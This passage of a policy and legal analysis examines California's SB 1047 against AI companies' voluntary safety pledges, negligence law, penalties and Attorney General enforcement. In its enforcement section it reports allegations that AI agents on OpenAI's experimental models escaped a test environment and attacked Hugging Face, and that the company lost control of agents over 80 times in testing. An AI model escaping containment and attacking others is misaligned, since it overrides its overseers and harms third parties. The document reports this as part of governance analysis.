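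Federal policy also influenced other parts of the bill. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, noted that SB 1047 drew on concepts from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Kohler traced the bill's computing thresholds to the same order. Some of the bill's provisions therefore came from government orders, which companies had never been asked to endorse.

Under the whistleblower rules in section 22607, a developer could not have stopped employees from going to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punished them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules. Employees would also have been protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.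 Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have counted as employees. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern.

No pledge in either document covers any of this. The White House signatories had promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but not to protect insiders who reported misconduct. Anthropic let its staff report concerns about its safety policy anonymously, though only to one of its own officers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies called on the companies to commit to principles of openness. The letter came less than two weeks after the Seoul summit, which suggests its signers did not think the companies had already made such a commitment.

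### Pledges that the bill left out

The comparison also has to run the other way, because the bill could have codified some promises while ignoring others. Of the eight White House pledges, only those on red-teaming and on protecting weights have a close counterpart in it. The pledges on information sharing and public reporting have partial ones. The other four have none:

- **Finding flaws:** The bill did not require bounties or prizes for outsiders who discover weaknesses.
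- **Watermarking:** It did not require developers to label AI-generated audio or images. California already had a law telling a state official to study how to establish where digital content comes from.
- **Research on bias and privacy:** It did not require any research on societal risks.
- **Using AI for social problems:** It did not require developers to work on cancer or climate change. It did propose CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but the state would have been responsible for that.

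SB 1047 partly matched the companies' pledge on public reporting but left out most of what they had promised. They had agreed to tell the public about each major model's limitations, suitable uses and effects on fairness. A developer could have complied with the bill without publishing a report on any particular model.

These omissions were at least partly deliberate. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. According to Kohler, Wiener replied that other bills addressed many of those problems. The omissions barely weaken his claim about testing for catastrophic risk, but they mean that "codifies commitments" applies only to a selection of the pledges, mostly those about catastrophic risk.

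### Different companies, models and copies

SB 1047 would have applied to any person or non-governmental organisation that trained a covered model, whether or not they had signed a pledge. Signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce would have had no duties as developers unless they trained a model large enough to be covered.

The bill and the pledges also differed in which models they covered. The bill's criteria were training computation and cost, while the pledges mostly compared a model with its rivals. A model that lagged behind its competitors could still fall under the bill if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, though it probably wouldn't fall under the pledges. The pledges alone could cover a leading model that was trained efficiently enough to stay below the bill's thresholds.

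CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The real number above 10^26 was probably higher, because developers often keep these figures private and Epoch AI has to estimate them. The bill's $100 million cost requirement could have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

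The bill and the pledges differed most in scope on models with public weights, which the White House pledge on weights did not cover. The bill's duties on safeguards and release also applied to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. Its duties on shutdown and incident reporting applied only to derivatives the developer controlled, but the ban on unreasonable risk had no such limit. A company like Meta, which had signed both sets of pledges and released its models' weights, would have had to consider before each release how other people might modify the model.

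Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made it a covered model. The June committee analysis doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) could begin to alter a model. That is about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures that the committee cited but warned might be unreliable. The final bill kept the 3 × 10^25 threshold.

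The final definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried the committee. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative more simply, as any copy or modified version. The error might not have mattered much, because developers had to account for later modifications in their tests, whatever those modifications cost.

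### How much of the claim the text supports

Four of the thirteen duties in the table closely match a joint pledge, five match in part and four do not match. The close matches are testing, the written protocol, its publication and cybersecurity. These duties are central to the bill, and they support Wiener's narrower statement that the large companies had already committed to safety testing. His broader statement, that SB 1047 codified the companies' commitments, is accurate for these four duties but not for the others. A company that had kept every joint pledge would still have needed to hire an auditor, build a way to shut down its models and open an anonymous channel for its staff to comply with the bill.

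## Who decides whether the precautions were good enough

Even where a duty in SB 1047 closely matched a pledge, the bill would have changed who judged whether a company had done enough. The Seoul commitments let a company set its own risk thresholds, decide whether its model had crossed them, and revise its approach as long as it explained the change publicly. Under the bill, a company would still have written its own safety and security protocol, but a court could have asked whether the protocol and the company's conduct showed reasonable care.

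The final text of SB 1047 set two standards for developers. A developer had to make sure its staff implemented its safety protocol "as written", which bound the company to its own words. It also had to take reasonable care when it designed its tests, chose safeguards before release and took any "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. The protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy this duty of care if they worked, so a company could not have decided what counted as reasonable care by defining it in its protocol.

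An auditor would usually have judged the precautions before a court did, because the yearly audit also covered the duties of care. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) warned that the wording of this audit requirement was worryingly ambiguous, and that badly run audits might stray from the bill's core safety aims. The bill did not make an auditor's opinion binding on a court.

### From ruling out danger to taking care

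The drafts of SB 1047 used three different standards between March and August 2024. In the March draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about its model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. This determination exempted the developer from most of the bill's duties. Without it, the developer could still train the model but had to put safeguards in place first. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training.

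The company made the determination itself and certified it under penalty of perjury. The draft treated a company that made a good-faith mistake as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but told the committee that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It asked for audits by the state or independent firms.

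The March draft also required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included the safety practices and testing procedures of companies with comparable models. A precaution that one company took voluntarily could therefore have become a legal duty for its competitors. A coalition of trade associations objected that nobody could tell what would qualify as an industry best practice.

The April version of the bill renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. By early June, the test was whether the developer could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous. The bill specified that this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Some opponents nevertheless claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a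 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists this claim among the most significant false ones about the bill and says it probably contributed to the standard's removal.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, so the bill required every developer of a covered model to meet the reasonable assurance standard in its protocol and tests. The committee's amendments also gave competitors' practices less weight by removing both the duty to implement covered guidance and the rule that a risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it.

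The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The new standard depended less on what a developer could show about its model and more on what the developer had done. A company that had tested a model thoroughly and still could not tell whether it was dangerous might have taken reasonable care without giving reasonable assurance. Brookings judged that the amendment probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance.

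The bill still separately banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk," and its text made no exception for a developer that had been careful. It is unclear how a court would have treated a company that took every sensible precaution and still released a model with such a risk.

### Four factors, none of them decisive

Section 22606(b) of the final bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

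1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol and the way the developer carried it out were worse than, similar to or better than what its closest competitors did;
4. how thoroughly it had studied, recorded, assessed and controlled the risk that its model would lead to a critical harm.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have won its case just by proving that it had followed its protocol, nor could the state have won just by proving that a competitor's protocol was better.

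In July, one AI company, Anthropic (2024), had proposed to the Assembly's appropriations committee that the quality of a company's protocol should help determine whether it had exercised reasonable care. Anthropic described such protocols as public documents that record what companies believe reasonable care requires. It wanted their quality to be considered only after a catastrophe, and otherwise wanted companies to be free to choose what their protocols contained. The final bill made protocol quality one of four factors and did not limit any of them to cases where a catastrophe had occurred.

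The comparison with similar developers would have done the most to change the legal significance of the pledges. A company that published a safety framework in 2024 was making a promise about its own conduct. If it had used that framework as its protocol under SB 1047, the framework would also have become evidence of what its competitors should be doing. For example, the state could have asked Google DeepMind why it planned to test its models less often than OpenAI did. Google DeepMind might have had a good answer, such as a wider safety margin in each test, but it would have had to give it in court. A developer that had signed no pledge would have faced the same comparison.

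Unlike the March draft, this version did not require developers to copy their competitors' practices. They had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from standard-setting bodies, but they could depart from those practices if they could defend the decision.

Courts already use industry practice in much the same way. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, noted that courts treat a failure to meet industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small sample of reported cases on technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never settled a case for the defendant, and that breaching one was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. The bill's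 phrase "relevant but not conclusive" fits that pattern.

Using companies' promises as evidence could also have made them more cautious about what they promised, because a demanding protocol gives the state more chances to show that a developer failed to follow it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since what they find can be used against them. The bill's factors partly countered this incentive by giving developers credit for a strong protocol and a rigorous investigation. It is hard to say which effect would have been stronger.

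### The tugs without radios

American courts have long held that an industry cannot protect itself by keeping its standards low, even if companies' practices are evidence of what care requires. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a shipping case.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds the evening before the storm, but neither crew heard it because the only radio receivers on board, which belonged to the tugs' masters, were not working. Four other tows had already sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast. The tugs' owner could fairly point out that only one line supplied radios, so the industry had no general custom of doing so.

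Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable anyway. The radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and forecasts were available twice a day. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He concluded, "Courts must in the end say what is required."

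Hand also gave a narrower reason, which fits the AI industry of 2024 more closely. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom. Hand wrote that a court could then at least say that those who had thought a radio necessary were right and the others "too slack". By August 2024, some frontier developers had published safety frameworks and others had not, and the published frameworks differed considerably. A court following Hand could have taken the more careful companies as its guide.

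The comparison has limits. Everyone knew what a radio did and that it worked, whereas companies were still working out how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards have appeared unusually early, before the field has stable engineering norms or much experience of accidents. They expect courts to use the standards mainly to inform expert testimony, and not to treat compliance as a guarantee against liability. A ruling from a maritime case in another part of the country also would not have bound a California court, though first-year law courses commonly teach the principle.

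### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, which they also use as their protocols under SB 1047. Each releases a covered model that criminals then use to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, causing more than $500 million of damage. In each case, the state argues that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

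**Alder follows a weak protocol.** It calls for one afternoon of testing, in which staff ask the model a fixed list of questions about hacking. If the model refuses most of them, Alder may release it. The staff follow the protocol exactly. Alder's competitors spend weeks testing for the same risk and let testers connect their models to real hacking tools.

Alder can say that it followed its protocol, which counts in its favour. But the protocol is poor and worse than those of comparable developers, and the investigation was superficial, so Alder would probably lose under SB 1047. The result under the Seoul pledge is different, because Alder set a threshold, assessed its model as falling below it and went ahead, as it had said it would. Critics could call the framework inadequate, but they would struggle to show that Alder had broken its word. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the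 claim that SB 1047 added only enforceability, because a law that simply enforced Alder's own promise would have given the state no case.

Birch has promised a strong protocol, with six weeks of testing by outside experts before any release. Two weeks in, the experts have found nothing alarming, and a competitor announces a new model. Birch stops the tests and releases its own model.

Birch has broken the duty to implement its protocol as written, even if two weeks of expert testing is more than any other company does. Whether it also failed to take reasonable care is less certain, and a court could find the first violation without the second. Birch's protocol was better than its competitors', and its shortened tests may still have matched theirs, but it departed from its own plan and cut short an unfinished investigation for commercial reasons.

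Birch has also broken a promise in its own framework. It may not have broken the Seoul pledge to hold back a model whose risks are too high, because it could say its assessment after two weeks put the risk below its threshold. Without SB 1047, Birch would probably have faced bad publicity and perhaps a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Here the bill comes close to what Wiener claimed for it, because it lets the state enforce a promise the company chose to make.

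Birch could instead have rewritten its protocol before stopping the tests. The Seoul text allowed such a change if the company explained it publicly. SB 1047 allowed it too, if Birch followed its protocol's amendment procedure and published the new version within 30 days. But Birch would also have had to keep dated records of the revision, which the state could have used to show that the company had weakened its protocol just as a competitor was about to launch. A court would also have judged the quality of the weaker version.

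**Cedar matches its peers in a lax industry.** It tests its model as thoroughly as its competitors do and follows its protocol throughout. After release, no company in the industry monitors its customers' activity for signs of an attack, although cheap, reliable software for this is available and would have caught the criminals.

Cedar did what it said it would do, and its protocol is comparable to everyone else's. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still decide that the whole industry had fallen behind. The state would have a harder case than against Alder because it could not point to a more careful competitor. It would need experts to show that the software worked and was worth its cost. If even one competitor had used the software, the state's case would be much stronger.

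The pledges would give no grounds for complaint against Cedar or its competitors, because each company chose its own threshold and safeguards, and none promised to monitor customers. Voluntary commitments can hold companies only to precautions they have agreed to, so they cannot require one that every company left out.

### Unpredictable, but not new

Cedar's case also shows why companies might have found the law hard to plan for. Cedar could have read every competitor's framework, matched the best of them and still not known whether a court would find its precautions adequate. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged a version of this problem. It noted that reasonableness is a common legal standard, but that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and requirements that people might struggle to interpret them. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI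 Landscape*, from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, called reasonableness standards "notoriously tricky to define in the law". It illustrated the difficulty using a test associated with the same Judge Hand.

Under that test, which Hand set out in 1947, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $1 million and would prevent a $500 million loss. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 100, the testing is worth $5 million and the developer must do it. At 1 in 10,000, it is worth $50,000 and the developer can skip it. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and a court would choose between their estimates after the loss had occurred.

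The objection is especially strong for pledges, because companies expected to interpret their pledges themselves. A company that promises "significant attention" to cybersecurity risks expects to decide how much is significant. It might have promised less, or used narrower words, if it had expected a court to decide. Anthropic told the Assembly that its leaders had spent months refining its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying the policy to a product launch for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic could resolve those ambiguities itself while the policy was voluntary, but the state could have disputed its reading if the same text had been its protocol under SB 1047.

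Supporters of the bill replied that AI developers already owed reasonable care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", with no exemption for AI companies. Brookings argued that SB 1047 largely clarified what this existing duty meant for frontier developers. Anthropic likewise wrote in August that the bill "clarifies existing tort law", the law under which people sue for injuries. Later lawsuits support the point, since they needed no law like SB 1047. Ramakrishnan reports that American courts have begun to hear the first major batch of such suits over general-purpose AI models, including one filed against OpenAI in California in August 2025.

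This reply is persuasive about the standard itself. Reasonable care was just as open-ended before the bill, and companies never had the final say on their precautions once someone had been hurt. A voluntary framework could already have been evidence in a negligence suit, since Hurwitz and Lu include companies' internal policies among the standards courts consider.

Even so, the bill would have changed a company's legal position. In an ordinary negligence suit, an injured person has to prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. SB 1047 would have made reasonable care a duty under state law from before training began, and would have required developers to produce much of the evidence a court could use to judge them. It would also have left existing liability in place, so a developer that satisfied the state could still have lost a suit brought by someone its model harmed.

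## What enforcement by the Attorney General added

A court can judge a developer's precautions only if someone sues, and its ruling changes little unless it can order a remedy. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General bring such cases. But the Attorney General and the federal government could already sue companies that misled the public, so how much the bill added to enforcement depends on what could already happen to a company that broke a pledge.

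### What a broken pledge could already cost

The most likely consequence of breaking a voluntary commitment was bad publicity. AI companies still make promises on those terms. In September 2026, six of them signed new White House pledges on internal controls and independent audits. Duball described the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

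A company could also end up in court for breaking some pledges. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary published four days after the White House announced the pledges in July 2023, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce them "for what they are" under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or actually did.

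Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC had already used this law to sue companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including a scheme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The commission judges a statement by its overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so loose wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute. Kelley Drye thought the pledges on testing and public reporting were already specific enough to enforce. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, added that keeping those pledges would produce documents the commission could use as evidence.

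Deception law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, though. A statement is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose. Someone picking a chatbot may care how the company handles personal data, but few people pick one because its developer tested whether it could help make a nerve agent. The victims of an attack with that nerve agent may never have used the chatbot or read the company's promises.

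The law also covers only false or misleading statements. A company that promised little, or openly withdrew a promise before acting against it, has not deceived anyone. The FTC cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it often negotiates a long-term settlement called a consent decree. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* notes that the FTC can impose fines only if the company violates the decree.

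FTC enforcement also depends heavily on the commission's priorities, which have changed since 2023. Mondaq's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* cites the FTC's decision in December 2025 to set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI policy. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy on deception by AI companies, but it was about firms that steer their models' behaviour against consumers' expectations.

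State attorneys general can act when the FTC does not, because every state has its own consumer protection law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) responded to the FTC's proposal on behalf of 20 states, including California, and the District of Columbia. They opposed the proposal but agreed that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their models, and that the companies may be legally accountable for them.

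California's main tool is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta used it against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. That July, AI agents running on the company's experimental models broke out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its internal policies. He also calls the company's testing a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

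The state wants court orders to end these practices. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, restitution, and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Arizona has brought a separate deception case over the safety of ChatGPT, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

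Without SB 1047, Bonta could still cite OpenAI's safety assurances against it and ask a judge to change how it tests its models, though OpenAI may still win the California case. He had to argue that the assurances were misleading or that the testing was a nuisance, and he sued only after an attack on another company. SB 1047 would have let the state sue over a missing precaution, whatever the company had told the public.

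### Who could sue, and for what

Section 22606 of the California Legislature's final text gave the power to sue over violations of the bill to the Attorney General alone. The one exception was in the whistleblower rules, under which an employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for a temporary order. The Attorney General could seek any of the following:

| Remedy | When it was available |
|---|---|
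| Penalty on a developer: up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation, 30% for any later one | Only if a violation from 2026 onward caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Penalty on a cloud operator or auditor: up to $50,000, then up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations | No harm required |
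| Penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules | If the violation would also break the state's Labor Code |
| Injunction (a court order to do or stop something) or declaration that the developer broke the law | No harm required by the bill |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Under the general law on damages |
| Legal fees and costs, and any other relief the court thought appropriate | No harm required by the bill |

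The harm that made a developer liable to a penalty could have been far smaller than the "critical harms" that Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill gave as the threshold for fines. The final text required only some injury, property damage or theft, so a violation that let a criminal wreck one company's servers could have been enough. A developer that neglected its security and lost its model weights to hackers might also have owed a penalty, because the text counts "theft or misappropriation of property" without saying that the property must belong to someone else.

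Two further clauses went beyond anything in the pledges. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access to its products. The other would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

Private plaintiffs might also have been able to enforce SB 1047. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* observes that consumer law can allow individuals to seek an injunction against conduct that breaks another law, even if that law gives them no right to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and SB 1047 explicitly left other laws in force. Customers who had lost money might have tried to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the bill, although it is unclear whether a court would have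 let them.

### How large the penalties could be

The penalty depended on the cost of renting the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices at the time of training. An earlier draft used the same method. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz approved of it because a developer could not shrink the penalty by reporting low costs. The calculation left out salaries, data and abandoned training runs.

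For models whose computing cost was $100 million and $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been:

| Computing cost | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $700 million |

A court could have awarded less. It is also unclear whether several failures in a single release would have counted as one violation or several, which makes a large difference because the rate rises to 30% after the first violation.

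The cap on penalties depended on the cost of training the model, not on the harm it caused. In a $500 million disaster, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been 2% of the loss if the model had cost $100 million to train, and 20% if it had cost $1 billion. A developer responsible for a catastrophe would have had more to fear from lawsuits for damages, which people could already bring under negligence law.

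The Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalty is far smaller than these figures, but it applies to each violation. The state would need to prove 4,000 violations to reach $10 million and 40,000 to reach $100 million. If a court counted each misled customer separately, a company with millions of users in California could owe more under existing law than under SB 1047.

### Enforcement before anyone is hurt

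Suppose a developer trains a $1 billion model and writes a respectable safety and security protocol, but never publishes it. The developer has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty if the violation neither harmed nor endangered anyone. The Attorney General can only seek an injunction ordering publication, a declaration that the developer broke the law, and the state's legal costs. The case is probably over if the developer then publishes, but the court can punish it for contempt if it disobeys the order.

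Another developer, with an equally expensive model, has a protocol that requires it to monitor for customers using the model in cyberattacks, but turns the monitoring off to save money. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network, and patients die. The developer faces a penalty of up to $100 million, or $300 million if it has violated the law before, as well as damages, and perhaps punitive damages if it acted with malice or something close to it. The state has to prove that the violation caused the deaths, which could be difficult if the criminals had other tools.

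Developers would rarely have been fined for breaching the bill's paperwork duties, because a missing document seldom injures anybody. One of these duties, publishing the protocol, was among the closest matches to a pledge. Enforcing it amounted to a court order to do what the company had already promised, which is about as close as the bill came to making a pledge enforceable without adding anything else. A cloud company that failed to check its customers' identities, however, could have been fined even if no harm resulted, though the fine would have been much smaller than a developer's.

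The 3 July version of the bill, in the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, allowed the percentage penalties for any violation from 2026 onward, whether or not it caused harm. Courts could issue injunctions only if the model had already caused harm or was an imminent threat, but those injunctions could include orders to shut the model down or delete it. The August amendments added the harm condition to penalties and removed it from injunctions. They also removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, although the court could still order any relief it thought appropriate.

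Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, said the change to injunctions brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which an injunction requires a threat of irreparable injury. He called the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". If he was right, even the developer with the unpublished protocol might have escaped an injunction, because it is hard to describe a missing document as an irreparable injury. In an exchange about Zvi Mowshowitz's guide, someone asked whether the state could sue a developer for having no protocol. The reply was that having no protocol would violate the statute and the state could seek an injunction. The bill's text supports that reply because it authorised injunctions for any violation, but a judge would have had to decide how much that wording relaxed the usual test.

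A developer might also have objected on free speech grounds to an order to publish. In 2023, Nonnecke cited this as a reason to value voluntary commitments. A court had struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, and Nonnecke expected a law compelling AI companies to open up their data and models to face a similar challenge. Publishing a safety framework voluntarily avoids this problem.

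### How the state would have learned of a violation

The Attorney General's office has many lawyers but was not set up to evaluate AI models. In the July version of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' compliance certificates every year, published summaries and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The August amendments dropped the division and, as Calvin explained, moved its three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Those tasks were updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors, and did not include advising the Attorney General on violations.

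Removing the perjury penalty also weakened the certificates. *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (THE Journal, 2024) reported that only civil penalties remained for false statements. But Section 22606 contains no separate penalty for them, and Calvin said that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply.

Even so, the state would have known much more than it does when it enforces a voluntary pledge. Developers would have had to send the Attorney General their protocols, compliance statements, audit reports and reports of safety incidents. The suit against OpenAI shows how much this might have mattered. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Bonta also says OpenAI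 answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence.

These are one side's allegations. SB 1047's narrow reporting duty might not have covered all 80 incidents, but the state would have learned of any that qualified without needing a subpoena or waiting for the victim to notice. These regular reports may have been the bill's largest addition to what the Attorney General could already do before a disaster.

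### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, which had signed both sets of pledges, conceded much of Wiener's case in its letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee (Anthropic, 2024). The company called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks promised in Seoul. It had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train a covered model. It also wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

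Anthropic nevertheless refused to support the bill as it stood. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking a rule before anyone has been hurt. The July version would have let the state seek large penalties for a protocol it considered inadequate. Anthropic thought that this might suit a mature industry, but that best practice in AI safety was still a matter of original research. It saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about which precautions worked and force companies to follow its mistakes.

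It therefore proposed letting the state act before a catastrophe in only three situations:

- a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, whose content would be up to the company;
- a company made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

The quality of a company's protocol would matter only after a catastrophe, when a poor protocol could make the company liable. Anthropic called this deterrence, meaning that companies would take good precautions to avoid being held liable for bad ones.

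A law like this would have been codification in almost the literal sense, at least until something went wrong. Each company would have written its own promise, and the state would have enforced it. Wiener's claim that the law added only enforceability fits this proposal better than the July bill, which also let the state challenge the promise's contents.

The proposal's weakness is that the state could not have acted against a company with a weak protocol until it was too late to prevent harm. Anthropic wrote that people who doubted catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril", but much of the peril would fall on other people. A company can also go bankrupt long before it has paid for mass casualties, so the threat of liability does little to deter it from risking them.

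Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's requests. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quoted him as saying that the amendments did not reflect all the changes the company wanted, but included several "very reasonable" ones. The final text treated the main requests as follows:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Penalties on developers required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
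| Leave the content of protocols to companies | Companies wrote their own, but had to take reasonable care |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Stop courts from ordering deletion of a model, and have the developer lock away a few copies instead | Deletion no longer named as a remedy, but not ruled out |
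| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |

In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed, though it was not certain, that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, and that companies like itself could probably manage the burden. This was short of an endorsement, but Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill.

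Two of Anthropic's remaining worries were about enforcement. One was that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". The other was the ambiguous wording on audits. The Government Operations Agency would have issued non-binding guidance on protocols but binding rules for auditors. Anthropic feared that the state might use audits to bring back the detailed supervision that was supposedly removed along with the Frontier Model Division, though its best understanding was that this would not happen.

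Anthropic counted the bill's honesty requirement among its main benefits, and wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. That overstated the gap, since both the FTC and the state could already sue over deceptive claims. Anthropic may also have overestimated what the bill changed. Section 22607 prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they were made "in a manner that violates" a part of California's business code that includes the Unfair Competition Law, or some other state law, so these statements were already illegal. The practical gain would have come from the published protocols and audits, which the state could have used to check a company's statements.

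### The complaint that the bill had lost its force

Two days after Anthropic's letter, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, attacked the same amendments for weakening the bill. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote that lobbying by the technology industry had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They had admired the original bill for its duty of care, its new agency and the Attorney General's power to sue negligent companies. They argued that the amendments removed the agency and let the Attorney General sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to punishing an oil company for careless drilling only after a disastrous spill.

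ITPro reported a similar objection from Bruna de Castro e Silva, an AI governance specialist at the company Saidot. She said the amendments had replaced a system meant to make products safe before release with one that dealt with safety "only after damage has occurred".

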